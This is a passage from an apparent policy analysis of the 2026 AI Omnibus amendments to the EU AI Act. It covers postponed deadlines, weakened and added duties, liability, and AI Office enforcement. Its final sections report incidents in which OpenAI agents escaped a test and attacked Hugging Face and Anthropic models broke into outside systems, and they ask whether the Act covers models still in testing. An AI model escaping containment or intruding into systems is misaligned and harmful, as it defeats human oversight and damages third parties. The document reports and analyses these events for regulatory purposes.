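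Whether a tool stays exempt then depends on what counts as a significant change. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment. An exempt tool has never had a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. The other part of the definition, a change in the system's intended purpose, is easier to apply but would rarely cover a CV-ranking tool that still ranks CVs. Replacing the tool's language model looks like a significant change, but retraining the existing model on last month's applications is much harder to classify. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

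Some exemption is defensible. A lift manufacturer should not have to redesign a safe, unchanged model in the middle of a production run, and recital 39 seems to have been written with such physical products in mind. But a software provider can copy its product at almost no cost, so one sale in November 2027 could exempt thousands of later ones. The rule gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, including those that would make a tool fairer. However, AI products change quickly, and a provider that leaves its tool unchanged for years will probably lose customers to better ones. Many exemptions may therefore end within a few years, but that depends on the market and on how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

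For systems that reach the market between the old and new cut-offs, the postponement can be permanent. The rules will still apply to a tool launched in 2028, but people whose applications go through one first sold in 2027 may never get the Act's full protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still protect those applicants, but neither makes the provider carry out the Act's checks before the first sale. Lawmakers could have given older high-risk systems in private use a final date for compliance, as they did for those in public use and for older systems covered by the rule on marking AI-generated content.

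### Whether the new dates will hold

When the law took effect in July 2026, its recitals still described the standards and the national authorities as delayed. The law requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with product-safety laws, and guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems after sale. Assessors already approved under those product laws may examine AI components if they meet certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The law sets no deadline for the harmonised standards, and its recitals only call on the Commission to ensure that supporting measures are ready "in due time".

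How late the standards can be depends on how much time companies need to prepare. The original plan gave them fifteen months between the standards and the first high-risk duties. To keep that margin before 2 December 2027, CEN and CENELEC would have had to finish at the beginning of September 2026, five weeks after the AI Omnibus took effect. In its proposal, the Commission treated six months as enough for Annex III systems, so the standards could be finished as late as June 2027. If they are ready at the end of 2026, companies will have eleven months, less the time the Commission takes to publish the references in the Official Journal. That would be tight for a small provider that has waited for the standards before starting, but better than in August 2026, when the duties were about to begin without any standards.

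Parliament's fixed dates do less to prevent a second delay than its emphasis on certainty suggests, because the Commission's plan had the same final dates and going beyond them would have required a new law in either case. Fixed dates may still help, since a company that knows when its duties begin has less reason to put off preparing in the hope that the Commission will not declare the standards ready. But the dates in the original Act were fixed too, and Parliament and the Council moved them within nine months of being asked. When companies plan for December 2027, they will remember that those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, while those that waited gained sixteen months.

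A second postponement would be harder to justify if the standards were available, and politically harder for governments that still had not named an authority two years after the deadline. If the standards are missing again, the 2025 argument for delay will apply almost unchanged, unless the Commission uses its power to adopt common specifications instead. The first postponement took a little over eight months to pass. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the Annex III duties begin.

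## Dilution: what the AI Omnibus removed, kept and added

The AI Omnibus moved dates and also changed what some companies have to do. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its November 2025 proposal, the amendments would save businesses, administrations and the public €297 million to €433 million without changing which AI systems the Act regulates or the substantive requirements for them. Parliament and the Council then rejected two of the Commission's cuts, made three changes to the rules for AI in physical products that the Commission had not proposed, and added two bans.

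### The three texts side by side

The last column of the table is based on the final law in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | AI Omnibus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage companies to ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any level |
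| Small mid-cap companies | Same rules as for large companies | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines | As proposed, but full fines for banned practices |
| Plan for monitoring a system after sale | Mandatory, with a binding template | Mandatory, with guidance | Mandatory, with guidance and a voluntary template |
| Registration of Annex III systems whose provider declares them not high-risk | Mandatory | Abolished | Mandatory, with two fewer entries |
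| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if "strictly necessary" | All providers and deployers, if "necessary" | All providers and deployers, if "strictly necessary" |
| Access to documents for equality bodies | Direct request | Request through the market surveillance authority | As proposed, but the authority must act without undue delay |
| Definition of "safety component" | Component with a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | No change | Narrower meaning of "safety function" |
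| Products whose own law gives equivalent protection | AI Act duties apply in full | No change | Commission can limit AI Act duties |
| Machinery | AI Act duties apply directly | No change | Duties are to come through machinery law |
| Suppliers' help to providers of high-risk systems | General duty | No change | More specific duty, with fines |
| AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Banned |

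A few other changes only remove duplicate work. For example, a public body that must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights can now refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. This simplifies the process without taking anything away from the people affected.

### Lighter duties for companies

The AI literacy duty is the clearest loss of existing protection because it had applied since February 2025. The Commission argued that a single rule for all companies did not work and burdened smaller ones. It wanted to replace the duty with encouragement from governments. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 5 March, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still took this approach.

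The proposal had drawn a joint response in January from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) recommended keeping an obligation on companies, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*.

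The final law keeps the AI literacy obligation but makes it much easier to meet. An inspector visiting a recruitment agency could previously ask whether the agency had done its best to give its staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now the agency can point to a training course, even if the recruiters learned little from it. A stricter rule will require competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but it does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

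Small mid-caps are companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises under the EU definition but have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. They can now describe their high-risk systems on a simplified form. The Commission still has to design the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The form could simplify the requirements or dilute them, depending on what it leaves out.

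For most breaches, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the Omnibus changed the limit to whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million has the same duties, but its maximum fine falls by 80%, from €15 million to €3 million. The Commission also wanted the lower limit to apply to banned practices, which would have cut this company's maximum fine for them from €35 million to €7 million. Parliament and the Council kept the higher limit.

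The Omnibus also lets more companies simplify parts of their quality management system, the internal procedures meant to keep a product compliant. The 2024 Act allowed this for firms with fewer than ten employees. All small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies can now do so, and a firm with 200 employees that makes diagnostic software could qualify. The effect will depend on the Commission's guidelines on what these firms may simplify, which must not lower the level of protection.

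Providers of high-risk systems must still write a post-market monitoring plan, which sets out how they will collect and review evidence of problems after sale, and include it in their technical documentation. However, the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template and list of contents for the plan. Providers can adapt their plans to their products, but inspectors will find it harder to compare plans or to show that a thin one breaks the law. The Commission also can no longer make codes of practice on general-purpose models and AI-generated content generally valid across the EU, though it can still assess whether a code is adequate.

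### Registration, sensitive data and access to documents

Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system used in an Annex III field such as recruitment as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The 2024 Act required the provider to document this conclusion and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to keep the documentation requirement but abolish the registration, which it considered disproportionate for such systems.

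But the provider itself decides that the risk is insignificant. Without registration, authorities could still have asked to see the written assessment, but they would have needed a complaint, a tip-off or their own survey of the market to find a recruitment tool whose provider had wrongly declared it harmless. The EDPB and EDPS firmly opposed the deletion, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council of the EU restored registration in its March text and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

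The final law keeps the registration duty for every provider that had it but deletes two of the required entries. *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus* (Böcker and Strehlau, 2026), which summarised the May deal, described the duty as retained in full. The deleted entries, which appear in the original list reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, were a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and the member states where the system is available. The provider must still state the system's purpose and which condition of Article 6(3) it relies on. A Portuguese authority can therefore see that a tool exists and which exemption its provider claims, but it has to ask the provider for the reasoning, and the required entries no longer show whether the tool is available in Portugal.

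The dispute over sensitive data involved both protection from discrimination and protection of personal data. To check whether a recruitment tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids it to process. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed to extend this exception to all AI systems and models and to the organisations using them, and to lower the standard to "necessary".

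A lower standard would have given data protection authorities weaker grounds to object when a company collected more sensitive data than its test required. But the difference was smaller than the wording suggests. The Commission's draft still required companies to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

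The final law restores the strict necessity requirement but keeps the extension. For systems that are not high-risk, and for deployers of high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The exception already applies so that providers can prepare for their duty to look for bias in Annex III systems, which starts in December 2027. This is probably a gain for people at risk of discrimination if companies use the exception, but nothing obliges them to do so before the duty starts.

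Parliament and the Council also accepted a change to how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents. Under the 2024 Act, these authorities could request documents directly. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, which obtains the documents from the company if necessary. Their access is no longer limited to Annex III systems, so it is wider in that respect. But an equality body investigating a hiring tool now depends on another authority that may be short of staff or have other priorities. The final law requires that authority to respond without undue delay, but sets no deadline. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

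### AI in physical products

AI in an Annex I product is high-risk if the product requires an outside conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Under the final law, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The law excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control. A system that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, but one that detects a person in the doorway would still be covered.

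This gives providers more influence over the classification, because they determine the intended purpose. But the law keeps the other half of the 2024 definition, which covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property. A system designed to make a lift stop more smoothly is still a safety component if a fault could injure passengers, whatever its provider calls it. For most products, the new definition therefore clarifies the law more than it dilutes it, though a supervisor who disagrees with a provider may still have to prove the danger.

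A related exception narrows the Act. If a product needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, its AI is no longer high-risk under the product rules. This could exclude a wireless smoke alarm that uses AI to recognise a fire, if its radio is the only reason it needs outside assessment.

Parliament and the Council also let the Commission limit AI Act duties for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent or better protection. These products include medical devices, toys and lifts. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which systems benefit and which duties it is limiting. The overall level of protection must not fall, and either Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decision.

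If the Commission applies these conditions strictly, a manufacturer will avoid doing the same risk analysis twice. Deciding what counts as equivalent is difficult. Medical device law has detailed rules on clinical safety, but the AI Act also requires providers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination. The new power does not yet dilute the Act, but it would if the Commission treated a strong safety rule as a substitute for a missing rule on discrimination.

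The law also lets manufacturers of many Annex I products test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before sale, outside a regulatory sandbox. The 2024 Act allowed this only for Annex III systems.

### Machinery, the hard case

A simple definition of dilution does not fully cover the change to machinery. Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk duties would have applied directly, for example, to an AI system that stops a robot arm when a worker's hand comes too close. The AI Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a Section B product.

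In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, security, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties begin for other Annex I products. The Commission's duty is weaker for aviation, where it only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts certain rules, and has no deadline for doing so. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

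If the Commission meets the deadline and copies the requirements faithfully, the manufacturer of the robot arm will have to do nearly everything the AI Act would have required, but under one law instead of two. The worker beside the machine will lose little protection. Bias checks should also survive where they affect safety, since a camera system that fails to recognise darker skin physically endangers some workers.

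Three differences remain. The list of rules that the Commission must reflect leaves out Article 26, which would have required a factory to assign trained people to oversee the robot's AI, keep its logs and inform workers about it. EU law on work equipment already requires employers to train and inform workers who use machines, but it was not written for AI. The AI Act's fines will not apply to these systems, so penalties will depend on what each country has set under the Machinery Regulation. Finally, the new rules will be health and safety requirements, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Software that evaluates workers' performance is listed in Annex III and remains under the AI Act, however, which makes this last difference less important.

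The timing for machinery is also less certain. The duties for other Annex I products start in August 2028 without any further decision, but those for machinery start only if the Commission has adopted the new rules, and it has already been late with its guidelines on high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the rules and can extend that period by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt them by early June 2028 at the latest. Adoption that late would leave manufacturers only two months to prepare, which could become an argument for delay.

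Moving equivalent duties into another law does not in itself dilute them, but for machinery the move dilutes employers' duties and the penalties. For manufacturers, it replaces a legal duty that had a fixed date with an instruction to the Commission to create a duty. Whether workers lose protection as a result will depend on what the Commission writes.

### New bans and duties for suppliers

From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, including fully synthetic material. Both bans also apply to systems already on the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

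For providers, the bans cover two kinds of system. The first is an app designed to produce such material, such as a "nudification" app that removes clothes from photographs. The second is a general-purpose image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and whose users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests and filtering its output. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so authorities and courts must decide how many successful attempts make a safeguard inadequate.

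Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of creating the material. The Act does not apply to private users, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate may commit a crime under national law, but only the company behind the app can be fined under the AI Act.

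The bans are a real addition to the Act, but they do not offset its losses elsewhere, because they protect people from different harms.

Parliament and the Council also strengthened a rule that could help the provider of a recruitment tool built on another company's AI. A small provider cannot document the weaknesses of a model it cannot examine. The 2024 Act already required suppliers of systems and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs. The new version explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, unless it has clearly ruled out such use. Breaches of these rules can now lead to fines.

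### The abandoned liability directive

The AI Act allows authorities to fine companies, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence and link a company's fault to the harm, though they would still have had to prove their damage and, in most cases, the fault itself.

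Suppose an applicant suspects a CV-ranking tool of rejecting her because of her ethnic background. If her claim was plausible and the provider or employer refused to hand over evidence about the tool, a court could have ordered the company to disclose it. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. She could then have relied on a presumption of causation if she showed that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm (such as the duty to use suitable training data), that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, and that the ranking had caused her damage. The company could have rebutted this presumption. Without the presumption, she would have to prove how a flaw in the data changed her own score, which few applicants could do or afford.

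The Commission announced in its work programme of February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that another liability law was premature before the AI Act and the new product liability rules had taken effect. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the work in Parliament's legal affairs committee, wanted to continue. Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so the deadlock was the Commission's prediction. Claimants lost a proposed right, but the withdrawal did not weaken any existing duty because the directive had never become law.

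The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases, including some where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

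The revised Product Liability Directive is more generous to a worker injured by a defective robot than the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have been. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not help a rejected job applicant, because it excludes discrimination and purely financial loss. She can still sue under anti-discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. But in *Meister* (2012) the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules do not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose any information can count against the employer.

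The postponement of the high-risk duties also affects product liability claims. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm they suffered. A patient injured by an AI medical device sold in 2027 will be able to use this presumption if the device broke medical device law, but not by citing the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which will not yet apply to the device.

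## Powers and staff: the AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The original 2024 Act set all three dates.

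Most of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules did not apply to general-purpose models. The high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards, on assessors and on authorities in 27 countries. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and the Act allows a code of practice to substitute for standards until they exist. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the code was finished and the duties for general-purpose models had applied for three months.

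The code was also late. It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began, but the Commission kept the start date, so late guidance doesn't always force a postponement. But the duties for models fall on a small number of companies, many of which had helped draft the code, whereas the high-risk rules also cover small firms that had no part in drafting it. Developers also had a year before anyone could fine them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, calls the AI Office's approach during that year "very cooperative".

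### From a request to a fine

The Commission exercises its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
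| Request for information | Ask for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation | Test the model, itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and if necessary its source code | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures | Tell the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern |
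| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must first see the preliminary findings and have a chance to reply |

The Commission does not have to go through every step. It can fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, even if the model itself complies with the rules. A developer can avoid a fine by offering commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

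A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office but cannot give orders to developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, it can send the Office a formal alert, which may prompt an evaluation.

### What happened to the code of practice

The Act describes the duties for the most capable models in a few lines, and the code's chapter on safety and security turns those duties into procedures. Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. About a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment.

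The first draft listed six systemic risks. Four of them survived every revision, and the final code requires developers to assess all four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation on a large scale

The automation of AI research was no longer a separate item on the list and became one of the capabilities that developers must consider as a possible source of risk. The second draft kept large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making a legal requirement optional, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

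On discrimination, the final code is stronger than the third draft but weaker than the first two. Developers must search systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they find. However, each developer decides whether discrimination by its own model is serious and widespread enough to count as a systemic risk.

There is a reasonable argument for treating discrimination differently. The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable models, and a simple program can reject job applicants from one ethnic group as easily as an advanced one. The rules for high-risk systems suit such a program better. But those rules will not apply to recruitment until December 2027, so the two changes together leave a longer gap than either would alone.

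The drafts were never law, so nobody lost existing protection. The final code weakened the first two drafts' treatment of discrimination but kept most of their other important safety procedures. Signatories must write down in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send a first report within five days of finding out.

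They must also have independent outside experts evaluate the model, unless it is as safe as one that has already been assessed or they looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and found none. The second exception could become important if there are too few evaluators for the number of models released.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

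A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act, but its duties are harder to determine. In November 2026 the commissioner responsible for technology, Henna Virkkunen, described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act itself requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, while the explicit requirement for outside evaluators is in the code. To hold Meta to that requirement, the AI Office would have to show that the state of the art now includes outside evaluation. Even for signatories, the code has what the AI Omnibus calls "limited legal effect". They can use it to show how they comply, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do.

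### New powers over chatbots and platforms

A chatbot and the model it is built on can have different supervisors. The 2024 Act gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union makes the Office the only supervisor of those systems and extends its authority to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. The text also gives the Office authority over AI systems that are part of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

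If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while an employer that used the tool would be supervised by its national authority. The national authority would also supervise a start-up that built a similar tool on the same model. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

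The Office's powers over these systems are more detailed than its powers over models. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although they may need a judge's permission. They can also order a company to preserve data. The Office can impose a penalty on a company of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that it ignores a binding request or order.

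This arrangement spares a company such as Google from dealing with national authorities that interpret the rules differently and, in some countries, have very few AI specialists. It also lets the Office combine what it learns about a model with what it learns about the chatbot built on it.

But exclusive competence means that no other authority can step in if the Office is too busy. A Dutch authority that suspected OpenAI's recruitment tool of breaking the law would have to send the Office a reasoned request. The Office would then have up to four months to say whether it would use its powers, and it could decline as long as it gave reasons.

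Since 2 December 2026 the AI Office has been responsible for enforcing the ban on AI-generated intimate images against companies whose image generators run on their own models. From December 2027 it will also receive these companies' reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

Under the Omnibus, the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" and with no number of posts specified. The Office can charge companies for the cost of supervising them, including staff costs, but only in cases of non-compliance, so it needs enough staff to find a breach before it can recover any money. The change is hard to classify because it adds legal powers, but if staffing does not keep up, the same people will have to divide their time among more companies and more rules.

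### How many people enforce the rules

Press reports in the summer of 2026 gave very different staff numbers because some counted one unit and others the whole AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the unit that evaluates the most capable models. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, identifies it as unit A3, one of six in the Office, and gives it 37 staff. The whole Office had about 145 employees in early August, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The same article cites an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 of them worked on the most capable models. The three figures for the unit are close enough that they could be counts of the same team on different days.

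AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gives a fourth figure, reporting that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. It is unclear whether these are new posts, perhaps for the tasks that the Omnibus added, or the existing unit presented as a new team. If they are new, the number of people supervising AI companies could roughly double.

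In February 2024 the Commission planned to staff the AI Office with about 100 people: 20 transferred from its technology department and 80 national experts and contract staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. By August 2026 the Office had almost 50% more than that. But the Office also promotes the use of AI, and its safety unit had 36 people, more than a quarter below the roughly 50 that CSIS had expected.

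Outside experts consider even 50 far too few. Eight think tanks and dozens of specialists asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Dagens PS reports that more than 150 people will probably be needed. Both figures must refer to staff working on the most capable models, since the whole Office already had 145 employees. Growing from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030 would require adding about 28 people a year, not counting replacements for those who leave.

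Recruitment has been slow, mainly because AI companies pay more than the EU's fixed salary scales allow. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, when the experts wrote the code of practice and the first duties took effect. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecommunications policy but not directly on AI safety.

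The unit is better described as under-resourced than as cut. It has grown from nothing, but it was smaller than expected on the day its powers began, and the new law extended the Office's responsibilities without guaranteeing any posts. AI Founders expects the small team to enforce the rules selectively, in response to complaints rather than through routine checks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. If it does, it will pay little attention to discrimination by general-purpose models, which the code already leaves largely to developers' judgment.

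*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026, two months after the powers took effect, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it.

### The first requests

Enforcement began soon after two disclosures in July. OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before the public found out, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 31 July the Commission had launched tools for whistleblowers and for users to report illegal conduct, according to AP. The AI Office also opened a channel for companies that build on others' models and appointed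 a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler.

According to Mätzler, the Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably the date of the announcement, since Virkkunen wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm works for the kind of companies that received the requests.

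One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. It asked for those summaries and for an explanation of how the companies comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* instead gives more than 30 as the total for both sets. The second set suggests that a small team can still check a simple duty across many companies, since anyone can see whether a summary is missing. Judging whether a developer has assessed the risk of losing control of its model takes far more expertise.

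It is unclear how much pressure the requests put on the companies. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and Stan reports that refusing one can by itself lead to a fine. But according to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Commission tried to fine a company for not answering a simple request about a model, the company would probably raise the question of whether the same rule applies.

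The Commission first named recipients in October. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel, whose members include Bengio, and spoke about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico. She then confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico reports that the Office had sent its requests on the panel's advice. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry on 14 October. The Commission had considered the information volunteered by the companies insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which draws on the Euronews report.

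This October inquiry may have been less new than it sounded. The reported subjects (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) matched those of the August safety requests, and AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* presented the news partly as the disclosure of company names that the Commission had previously kept secret. According to Virkkunen's account in ECO, the largest developers first received general questions, and on Friday 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific ones about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

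The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, a finding that either company had broken the law, or a fine.

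Four months without a formal decision don't by themselves show weakness, because investigations under the EU's other digital laws have taken much longer and the Commission has to build a case that will survive in court. But if the companies have corrected their testing practices so far, they have done so without an order from the EU.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may fail because of a limit in the original Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If a model escapes during a test before its release, its developer can argue that it was not yet a regulated model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were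 contesting the Act's reach on such grounds in October. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to the incidents.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a different reading. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading would explain why the Office asked which incidents had affected Europe.

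The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a company over the internet is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a provider sets up to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

Article 55 is more useful to the Commission because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models, and the definition excludes models in pre-release research. The Commission would have to persuade the EU's Court of Justice that the word "development" would have little meaning if Article 55 did not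 cover those models.

The answer may also differ between models. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack as the company's flagship, Sol. A developer would find it much harder to claim an exemption for pre-release work if customers were already using the model, even if the test was internal. The Commission could then examine whether the developer's risk assessment covered its own cybersecurity tests, without having to decide how the Act treats unreleased models.

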